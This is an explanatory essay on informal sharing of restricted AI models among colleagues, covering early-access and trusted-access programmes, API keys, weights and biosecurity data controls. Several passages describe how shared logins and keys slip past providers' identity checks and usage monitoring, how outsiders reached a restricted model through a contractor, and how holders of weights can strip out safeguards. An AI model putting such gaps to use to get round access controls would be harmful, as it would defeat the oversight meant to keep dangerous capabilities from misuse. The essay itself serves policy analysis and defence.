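# Informal sharing of access to powerful AI models among colleagues

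## What informal colleague access is and what it hands over

A university research group has an approved account for an AI model that its developer does not offer to the public. A visiting student needs the model for two more days to finish an experiment. A separate application would take weeks, so the account holder gives the student the login. The developer vetted the account holder but knows nothing about the student.

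Informal colleague access is the use of a restricted AI model or dataset by someone who was let in by an approved user rather than by the provider. The provider is the organisation that controls the model or dataset and decides who may use it. An approved user is someone the provider has admitted, by name or as a member of an admitted organisation. For example, custodians of human genome data generally set strict conditions for access, as Carter and Butchello note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). A researcher who meets those conditions can still pass a file to one who never applied.

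This differs from theft because the student has the account holder's permission, and both of them probably think of it as lending. It also differs from public release, in which the provider decides that anyone may have the model. It is harder to distinguish from authorised delegation, in which the provider allows an approved user to add people under its rules. For example, under Anthropic's plan for scientific teams, a principal investigator can add researchers in the lab once Anthropic has verified the investigator, according to *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), a study of how academic programmes hand out AI access. If the account holder had given the visiting student a seat on such a plan, and the plan's rules had covered visitors, the provider would have had a record of the student and the access would not have been informal.

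It can be hard to find out whether the rules cover visitors. Lavinda coded the public terms of ten programmes in two separate model-assisted passes. Nine programmes stated who was eligible to apply. One pass found that five programmes did not state who is responsible for added participants and for how the access is used, while the other pass found seven, mostly because the passes disagreed over whether a duty to administer the account amounts to liability. The exact count is therefore uncertain, and private agreements may cover what the public terms leave out. Still, at least half of these programmes told the public more about who could apply than about adding other people.

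The receiving institution can be just as unclear. Lavinda, who had won a 25-seat workspace, asked a US university whether supervised student researchers could use it, and after 18 days had received only an automated ticket. This is a single first-hand account, and Lavinda does not report giving students access without an answer, though a less patient investigator with a deadline might have.

### Four routes

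An early-access programme lets chosen people or organisations use a model before, or instead of, general release. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early use of forthcoming models through its API, which lets users send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) barred researchers from sharing their access rights with anyone and allowed the company to review prompts and answers and withdraw the service without notice. If a researcher let a labmate use the model, OpenAI could read the labmate's prompts but would attribute them to the researcher, because only the researcher had applied.

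Some providers grant access to whole organisations and share the checking with them. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for a trusted-access scheme, a standing arrangement that unlocks restricted capabilities for users who pass identity and purpose checks. OpenAI verifies the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer promises to monitor its own people, with periodic reviews of who has access and a named person responsible for insider threats. So the person using the model may be someone only the customer has checked. It is also not always clear who counts as the customer's own people. Outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 partly because one of them worked for a contractor, as Fortune (2026) reported from Bloomberg's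 account.

Researcher API grants, which give free or extended model access to researchers who apply, carry much less risk. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes up to $1,000 of credit, valid for twelve months, granted after a review of the proposal and of whether the applicant and institution are genuine. The credit can be used only for publicly available models. Anthropic likewise excludes nonpublic and experimental models from its External Researcher Access Program. A student who borrows an account funded this way therefore usually gets a model that the student could have paid for. The provider loses some control over its subsidy, and its usage records attribute the student's work to the grantee. This matters for fairness and for tracing abuse, but it does not give the student access to a secret capability. A grant with wider permissions than a paying customer gets would belong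 with early access. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* prohibit giving away, trading or selling credits.

Colleagues may also simply share a credential, which is anything that proves a right to enter, such as a password, an API key or a hardware security key. This happened with the visiting student, and it can happen inside an early-access programme, under a grant or on an ordinary paid account. The provider checked whoever opened the account, but afterwards it sees only requests carrying a valid credential. A login from another country might hint at a second person, but the provider gets no such hint when a colleague down the corridor uses the account on the same network and during the same working hours.

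One API key can legitimately carry requests from many strangers, because OpenAI's services agreement allows customers to build the API into applications they offer to end users. Use of a key by several people therefore does not prove a breach. OpenAI's help centre describes a safety identifier that developers can add to requests, which links signs of abuse to a particular end user without revealing who that is. But the customer has to supply the identifier, and someone who lends a key as a favour has little reason to do so.

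Handoffs between collaborators are the least visible route. When a postdoctoral researcher leaves or a co-author elsewhere takes over the analysis, the project folder moves with its scripts and results, and perhaps with a key saved in a settings file or a copy of the model. Often nobody decides to share access, which simply passes along with the project. The provider checked the earlier researcher for the earlier project, but the successor now uses the model. The provider sees activity carry on much as before if the successor inherits a working key, and sees nothing if the successor inherits a copy of the model.

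### What changes hands

The route determines who escaped a check. How much that matters depends more on the thing the newcomer receives.

The account holder may share only the model's outputs, such as text, code or predictions. They can run a student's prompts and email back the answers, so the student never uses the model directly and the provider's filters have already acted on every request. However, nobody can retrieve the answers once they are sent, and a large collection is more valuable than any single answer because someone can train another model on it. OpenAI forbids its early-access researchers from using outputs for that purpose.

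A colleague who is given a login can do whatever the account holder can, including using any capabilities the provider unlocked based on the holder's credentials and stated purpose. OpenAI also warns in its account-sharing policy that sharing a login can expose personal data and payment details.

OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* defines an API key as a unique code that identifies a user's requests. A program can use the key without anyone signing in, so a person can paste it into a script and forget it is there. OpenAI recommends inviting each team member and giving each a separate key. Its *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* explains that this is partly because sharing makes usage harder to track.

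A hosted environment is a workspace on computers that the provider or a trusted host runs. The user works inside it and takes away results. Some environments allow more than an API does, letting researchers work with the model's internals but not download the model. Carter and Butchello suggest this arrangement for the riskier biological tools. Someone who lends a place in such an environment gives deep access to the model, but the model stays on the host's computers.

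A model's weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the provider. Carter and Butchello explain that a capable user who also has the accompanying code and enough computing power can run the model, develop it further and share it without oversight. That user can also remove safeguards built into it. Once a model has spread openly, its developer cannot retrieve it, as Meta found in 2023 when the weights of its LLaMA model leaked from a release meant for approved researchers. Withholding the weights may not prevent this loss of control if a colleague passes on both the code and the training data, since a competent group with enough computing power could use them to train an equivalent model.

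Hardware somewhat limits who can use a model file. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that personal computers are unlikely to run large and powerful models. This offers some protection against a stranger who has the file, but a colleague who shares the lab's computing cluster already has the machines to run it.

| What the newcomer receives | Can the provider revoke it? | Can the provider see use? | Can the provider's safeguards still act? |
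|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | No | It sees the original request, not what people do with the answer | Only when the model produces the answer |
| A login | Yes, though this may also cut off the approved user | Yes, under the approved user's name | Yes, as set for the approved user |
| An API key | Yes, by cancelling the key | Yes, by key, without knowing who is behind it | Yes, on each request |
| A place in a hosted environment | Yes, while the model stays inside | Yes, as far as the host keeps records | Yes, if the host keeps control of the software |
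| Weights | No | No | Only those built into the model, and the holder can remove them |

The large drop is between the last two rows. Every "yes" in the revocation column also depends on somebody knowing there is access to revoke. A provider that doesn't know the student exists will leave the login working, even if it could have closed it quickly.

Some providers already restrict model weights more tightly than hosted access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through a hosted interface, but gives the weights only to people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. An academic who shows a friend in industry how to use the hosted version gives them no access they could not already get. Sending that friend the weights overrides the provider's decision to withhold them, and the provider cannot reverse this later.

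### Letting people use a model without holding it

Arrangements that keep a model on the provider's side are all based on an idea called structured access. Toby Shevlane introduced the term in *Structured access* (2022) to describe developers who "facilitate controlled, arm's length interactions" with their AI systems instead of openly disseminating them. The aim is to let people use the safe capabilities while keeping the dangerous ones from spreading. Shevlane argues that this requires developers to restrict how people use the system and to stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Almost by definition, developers can't meet the second condition when users have the weights on their own disks.

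An API is the most familiar form. The provider can log who sends what, cap the number of requests, refuse some of them and close an account. Because of these controls, Carter and Butchello would relax the entry check for API users. They sort biological tools into four levels of risk. At the third level, anyone downloading the full model would have to be identifiable and legitimate and have a reason to use it, while users of a supervised API would only have to be identifiable and legitimate. They add that an API can widen access, because users do not need the hardware or much of the expertise that a downloaded model requires.

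The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access, from use through a single application, to an API, to an API that also permits fine-tuning (further training for a user's own purpose), to weights that anyone can download. Tighter access has drawbacks for honest users. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that people whom AI companies engage to test models for dangerous capabilities often get limited access and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. A researcher who finds their official access too limited has one more reason to borrow a colleague's broader access.

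Structured access governs how an account connects to a model but does much less to control who uses the account. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal to screen users of biological AI much as banks check for money laundering, explains that identity checks without monitoring miss misuse that develops gradually, while monitoring without verified identities cannot establish who was responsible. Even when a provider does both, a borrowed login defeats them because the records attribute the borrower's activity to the account holder.

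Colleagues share access even though providers' published terms generally forbid lending a login. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* bar individuals from sharing credentials or making an account available to anyone else. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) do the same and hold the account's owner responsible for everything that happens under it. OpenAI states on one help page that sharing API keys breaks its terms, but on another it says only that it does not recommend sharing a personal key, even with trusted coworkers.

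Informal sharing may be ungoverned in the sense that nobody is in a position to apply the rules. The provider can enforce them but sees only the account, while the approved user knows who has the login but broke the rule by sharing it. For its biology scheme, OpenAI relies on the user's organisation, which must report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. That works only if someone there finds out and is willing to report a colleague. It is an open question whether anyone in this chain can notice a borrowed login and would act on it, and the answer may well be different for a shared folder of model weights.

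## Deciding whether a model needs restricted access

When a provider restricts a model, it must vet applicants and watch accounts, some honest researchers wait or go without, and a student who borrows a login becomes a rule-breaker. If the model is harmless, these burdens bring no benefit. A provider should therefore decide whether a model needs restricting before deciding whom to admit. That decision depends mostly on four considerations, which are best taken in order because a clear answer early on can make the later ones unnecessary.

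The first step is to assess what the model adds to what is publicly available. The right comparison is the best model that anyone can download, together with search engines and textbooks. If a free model does the dangerous task equally well, restricting the new one mainly inconveniences people who follow rules.

A model can need restricted access for some capabilities but not others. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, gives it 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, while the best closed model in the comparison solved 293. Given these scores,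 providers had little reason left to restrict a model because it could find flaws, but they still had a reason to restrict one that could exploit them. Anthropic made roughly this distinction a month later. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, any Fable user can search source code for vulnerabilities, while filters still block riskier security work.

If the model does add something dangerous, it matters how bad misuse would be and whether anyone could undo the harm. Spam filters can catch a lot of machine-written spam. An attack on a hospital's computers is far worse, but engineers can patch the flaw and restore the systems, though patches take time to arrive. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached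 users, for roughly $1,000 each. An engineered virus that spreads between people is worse still, because it keeps spreading after the police catch whoever made it.

The third consideration is whether the provider can revoke access. It can for a hosted model but not for released weights, so it should be slower to release weights than to open an API, even for the same model. It can start with hosted access and open the model to more people as evidence comes in.

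### How long a restriction matters

The last consideration is how soon comparable models will be freely available. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking ability in mid-2026. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag for GLM-5.2. The model, released in June 2026, matched the cyber capabilities of a closed model from February 2026 and the overall capabilities of one from December 2025.

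In the most recent estimate, from October 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In May it found that the lag in general capabilities had averaged four months since January 2026. The cyber estimates come from different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. It is reasonable to plan for a lag of around half a year in cyber and somewhat less in general ability.

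The average lag of open models behind closed ones is a poor guide after a sudden jump in capability. AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has measured in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. It also warns against applying its cyber figures to other capabilities, so a provider of a biological model has no equally good figure to use.

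Half a year is a short time for an institution. If a restriction will matter for six months and an application takes six weeks, an approved researcher spends about a quarter of that time waiting. A restriction with no review date can also outlast its purpose. Once a free equivalent exists, it will probably also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

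In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) argues that freely available models are now so close to the frontier that governments can no longer confine offensive cyber capabilities to benign users. He may be right about the long run, but AISI treats the lag between closed and freely available models as time for defenders with access to the closed models to find and fix weaknesses. On that view, a six-month restriction is worth very little unless defenders use the time.

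### Where developers draw the line

The large developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that document, quotes its description of the "High" level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

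Above this is "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Restricting a model before there is proof that it is Critical is sensible when tests may miss what it can do, but some models will face restrictions they turn out not to need.

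Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for models' biological and chemical capabilities. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

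The table of thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy has no row for cyber capabilities, even though the company's best-known limited release concerned them. Anthropic said it kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company's explicit statement that its scaling policy did not require this. Other providers should expect to make similar decisions outside their formal policies, because published thresholds cover only the dangers their drafters had in mind.

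Since then Anthropic has mostly restricted functions instead of whole models. Fable and Mythos share the same weights. In November 2026, Anthropic offered Fable to everyone, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and let organisations doing beneficial work in those fields apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This spares most users an application, but filters make mistakes. Fable 5 falls back to a less capable model for some biology questions, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut these fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Before the update, many people with ordinary questions about lab results or symptoms were presumably getting the weaker model unnecessarily.

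Some of these thresholds use a baseline from the past. OpenAI's biology threshold measures help relative to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher one uses a hypothetical world with only the best models of 2023. This makes sense because, if each developer compared its model only with the latest rival, every release could look like a small step while the total danger grew. A fixed baseline can help a provider judge whether a capability is dangerous. The provider still needs the first step of the test to judge whether restricting one more model will keep that capability from anyone. It should also be wary of its own eagerness to argue that others are just as risky. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, when that argument plays a major role in going ahead.

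### Restricting data instead of models

One proposal for biology would act earlier, on the data that developers use to train models. It appeared in *Science*, where *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes an appeal by more than 100 researchers to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology. Accounts differ on what the researchers endorsed. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, while the companion paper credits them with more general support for data controls.

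The companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), details the framework, which sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them. These levels are unrelated to the similarly named safety levels of laboratories.

| Level | What falls in it | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | Open, with optional monitoring |
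| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | Managed access with logs |
| 2 | Data on host range, spillover between species, environmental survival or evading detection, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a secure environment |
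| 4 | Data on variants with those first three traits enhanced beyond natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, inside a secure environment |

Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus-related tasks because their developers left viral data out of training. When some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it improved at predicting their sequences and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Someone with the weights and the missing data can therefore restore at least part of the lost capability. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that developers can release more models openly if the dangerous data are under control.

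The framework's usefulness depends largely on whether its levels cover the right data. It assumes that measurements of what a virus does are especially valuable for training, but its designers concede that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If large amounts of ordinary sequence data are enough, the levels need redrawing. The rules would also cover only new data, so existing public data would remain available.

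Delay is the more practical objection. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), considers how the levels would have worked in the first days of that pandemic, when researchers everywhere needed data on a new human virus at once. The proposal would lift restrictions on pathogens causing a significant ongoing outbreak. This helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but less while a few laboratories are still trying to find out whether there is one. Under existing controls on human genetic data, committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on a request, and applicants can hardly ever appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed response times, appeals to a neutral body and public money for secure computing. Without those, I expect the objection about delay to hold for most of the upper levels.

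### The bird flu papers

Flu researchers had already faced a restriction that arrived before there was a way to share work under it. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both studies, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

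In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The government agreed, and promised a way for people with a legitimate need to get the full papers. The editor of *Science* said the journal's cooperation would depend heavily on that promise.

No workable mechanism was ready for sharing the full text only with people who qualified. Setting one up would have meant deciding who qualified and in which countries, who would hold the text, and how to stop recipients from passing it on, while complying with export-control and freedom-of-information laws. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts and officials in Geneva, who concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. They preferred publishing in full after a delay to publishing promptly with parts left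 out. Leading flu laboratories had already paused this kind of research, and the participants supported a longer pause.

The advisory board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the findings could help surveillance teams recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The dissenters still thought Fouchier's details too risky to print. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting's agenda was biased towards publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he obtained a Dutch export licence for it.

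The board changed its mind partly on the merits, so the case doesn't prove that withholding the details was a mistake. But without a way to share the details selectively, the only choices were to print everything or to print a paper that other scientists could not check. An AI provider that announces a restriction without a working application process puts its users in a similar position, except that they can also ask a colleague to share a login.

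### Open release against restriction

People who favour open release have three main arguments. Outsiders can examine an open model for faults its developer missed or kept quiet about. They can repeat an experiment years later, because no provider can alter or withdraw the copy they used. Open release also prevents a few companies from deciding who benefits from a powerful technology. AISI accepts much of this, and notes that some of its own safety research needs access to weights.

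A defender of restriction can answer the first two points fairly well. Vetted researchers can examine a model in a hosted environment, and a provider can promise to preserve old versions for them. The argument about power is harder to answer, because the provider would still choose the examiners and could turn away its critics. Having independent people decide who gets access and hear appeals would help, but the provider would have to give up some control.

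Advocates of restriction argue that open weights cannot be recalled after release and that users can strip out their safeguards. Advocates of openness reply that defenders need capable models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

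Papadatos's point is strong, but it is about speed, so it is a better argument for a delay than for permanent closure. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Two weeks may be enough to find weak safeguards, but it is too short for a hospital to update its machines, and anyone could remove the safeguards once the weights were released.

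### Two models through the test

Suppose a university group trains GLM-5.2 further to answer questions about soil chemistry. The base model is already free, and the extra training adds knowledge of soil. The most likely harm is a wrong answer about fertiliser, which a reader can check and the group can correct. The group could never recall the weights after publishing them, but this hardly matters when the likely harm is so small. Restricting access would not keep a dangerous capability from anyone, so the group should publish. A different problem, such as confidential farm records in the training data, could justify holding back, but removing the records would be better than vetting users.

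By contrast, Mythos Preview, as it stood in April 2026, needed restricted access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which draws on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, calls it a major advance in exploit development. Misuse could have disrupted hospitals or power supplies, and although engineers can repair software, they cannot undo all the harm done while it is down. Anthropic could close accounts as long as it kept control of the weights. This favoured hosted access for selected defenders and was a strong reason not to hand out copies.

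It is less certain how long the restriction will remain useful. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by six or seven months, which suggests a free equivalent of April's Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026. But GLM-5.3, released in August, was six to seven months behind, so it matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. In mid-October, the restriction therefore still appeared to be keeping some capabilities out of general circulation. A provider in this position should restrict the model and repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open-weight model appears, starting with exploit development, where the gap was widest.

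## Choosing who gets early access or a research grant

A provider that restricts access to a model can admit whole organisations or named people. If it admits an organisation, it checks the organisation, which then chooses the users. If it admits people by name, it checks each of them but learns little about their workplaces or colleagues.

Admitting organisations takes less work than admitting individuals, because one review can cover hundreds of users. The organisation can also notice things the provider can't, such as an employee's resignation. But the provider then relies on people it barely knows to judge the users for it, and the account settings can make this worse. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards on its models for security professionals. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a company on an Enterprise plan assigns this access to particular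 roles, but a company on the smaller Team plan can't restrict it, so every user gets it. If a ten-person firm on a Team plan has two security analysts, the other eight people get the access too.

Someone who joins the CVP as an individual gets access only for themselves, and Anthropic has seen their identity document. However, no employer has promised to supervise them, and if a freelancer lends out a login, there may be nobody nearby to object. Admitting people by name also requires a new application whenever a team gains a member, which is when lending a login is most tempting.

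A provider can approve an organisation and limit how many people it may add. Anthropic allows up to 75 users in the CVP's middle tier and 25 in its top tier, and every administrator in the customer's API console counts towards the limit. If a customer using the console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users is back within the limit. The limit forces an organisation to think about who needs the model. But counting seats does not reveal whether two people are sharing one, and a limit that is too low encourages them to share.

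### What to check, and in what order

It makes sense to check an applicant's identity first, then affiliation, purpose, security and the end date, because the provider can learn little from a stated purpose until it knows who is applying.

Individuals usually prove their identity with a government document. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI uses Persona, an identity-verification company, to check businesses that apply to its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak. OpenAI then checks their eligibility and suitability itself. These systems can go wrong, and OpenAI reports that it corrected a technical issue in its verification of individuals, removed access from the affected accounts and asked people to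 apply again.

An applicant may not have the authority to apply on behalf of the institution named on the form. OpenAI lets any employee start a company's Daybreak application but requires an administrator to approve and submit it. It also warns users of GPT-Rosalind, its restricted model for the life sciences, that one approval does not cover every department or lab that uses the same university's email addresses. A student in a neighbouring lab may therefore lack permission without realising it.

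An applicant's purpose is the hardest thing to verify, because anyone can write a plausible description of their research. Anthropic therefore asks for more proof at higher levels of access. Applicants for the CVP's lowest tier describe their security work. A testing firm that wants the middle tier can show a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, or membership of a recognised security body. A smaller firm without such proof can show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has done relevant work in the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A track record is much harder to fake than a written description, but it only shows what the applicant has done before.

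Providers rely heavily on the applicant's word about security. Organisations that apply for the CVP's middle tier attest, among other things, that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. OpenAI has a firmer test for individuals in Daybreak, who must register a hardware security key. An honest applicant can still be wrong about their own lab's security. A provider could learn more by asking who left the team in the past six months and when the lab closed their accounts.

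Setting an end date for access is easy, but providers can forget to do it. Anthropic's October 2026 guidance for the CVP allows the company to review, narrow or withdraw access but gives no expiry date. OpenAI can end an individual's Daybreak access if their security settings lapse, but that doesn't address a researcher whose project has finished. Providers should tie the end date to the project and make renewal quick, because a researcher whose access runs out in the middle of an experiment has a good reason to borrow a colleague's.

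### Project Glasswing and its successor

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to defenders in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

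In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how much harm an applicant could prevent, but not how well it would protect its access. Anthropic addressed that separately by requiring each newcomer to meet its security requirements first. Despite the original selection, outsiders had reached Mythos Preview in April through a contractor's worker.

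The chosen organisations used the model for its intended purpose. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. There is no way to tell from this figure whether a different 200 organisations would have done better. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than it could pick by hand.

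On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had covered only its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Red Team Access also covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's systems. Specialized Access, the top tier, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews its applicants together with the US government. Glasswing's members are moving to this tier and do not need new approval for current models.

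Because the government is involved, an approved user can lose access without doing anything wrong. Earlier in 2026, a US export-control directive suspended all access to Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

### Daybreak and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's cyber programme was called Trusted Access for Cyber until it became part of Daybreak. In June 2026 OpenAI described three levels of access under the old name, from the ordinary GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version built for specialised security work. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some general models, while Red covers more of the general models and adds specialised cyber models.

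In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI offered both tiers, Blue and Red, to approved individuals. By late November, its help page limited Red to approved businesses, with some exceptions, and individuals could apply only for Blue. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval beyond that for Red.

In OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. The test leaves out the routine defensive work that Blue is meant for, but the results suggest that a borrowed Blue login gives little help with advanced attacks, while a borrowed Red login gives a great deal. So it is reasonable to vet Red applicants more strictly and let Blue applicants in quickly.

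GPT-Rosalind began in April 2026 as a preview for qualified US companies and institutions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) records that it became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI set three conditions for access:

- The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit.
- It must have governance and safety oversight. The preview's application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, specified ways to report misconduct, controls on insider risk and one person accountable for safety.
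- It must keep access secure, admit only people with a defined and approved need, and remove them promptly when that need ends.

The third condition is the most relevant to colleagues sharing access informally, and it depends entirely on the organisation. The preview form required a government ID check of the person who submitted it, but that person might never use the model. The organisation decided which scientists needed access.

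Academic labs have their own route. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says a lab at a US university without an OpenAI Enterprise agreement should apply to the Rosalind Academic Plan through its principal investigator or designated lead. If the university has an agreement, the lab goes through the university's administrator or OpenAI's account team. The plan includes free seats but no API access, and the investigator, who knows the students, controls who joins. The plan does little for labs outside the United States, whose institutions need a business agreement with OpenAI.

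| Scheme and tier, late 2026 | Who may apply | What the applicant must show | Who chooses the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVP Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity, type of security work, basic account security | Administrator; on Team plans everyone gets access |
| CVP Red Team | Organisations | A record of testing work and stricter security | Administrator, up to 75 people |
| CVP Specialized | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, and work that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Administrator, up to 25 people |
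| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Identity and a defensive purpose; individuals also need a hardware key | Organisation's account owner |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Separate eligibility and single sign-on | Organisation's account owner |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university labs | Beneficial research, oversight and secure access | Account owner or principal investigator |

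### Research grants

Researcher API grants need lighter checks, since they usually pay for access to models that anyone can pay to use. OpenAI's grants of up to $1,000 are open to researchers actively affiliated with an academic or other research organisation, and to nonprofits that do research. OpenAI is especially interested in people with limited funding.

OpenAI reviews grant applications four times a year and expects successful applicants to receive their credits four to six weeks after a review ends. Someone who applies just after one review could wait about four months for a small grant. A researcher who changes university cannot take the credits along and must apply again.

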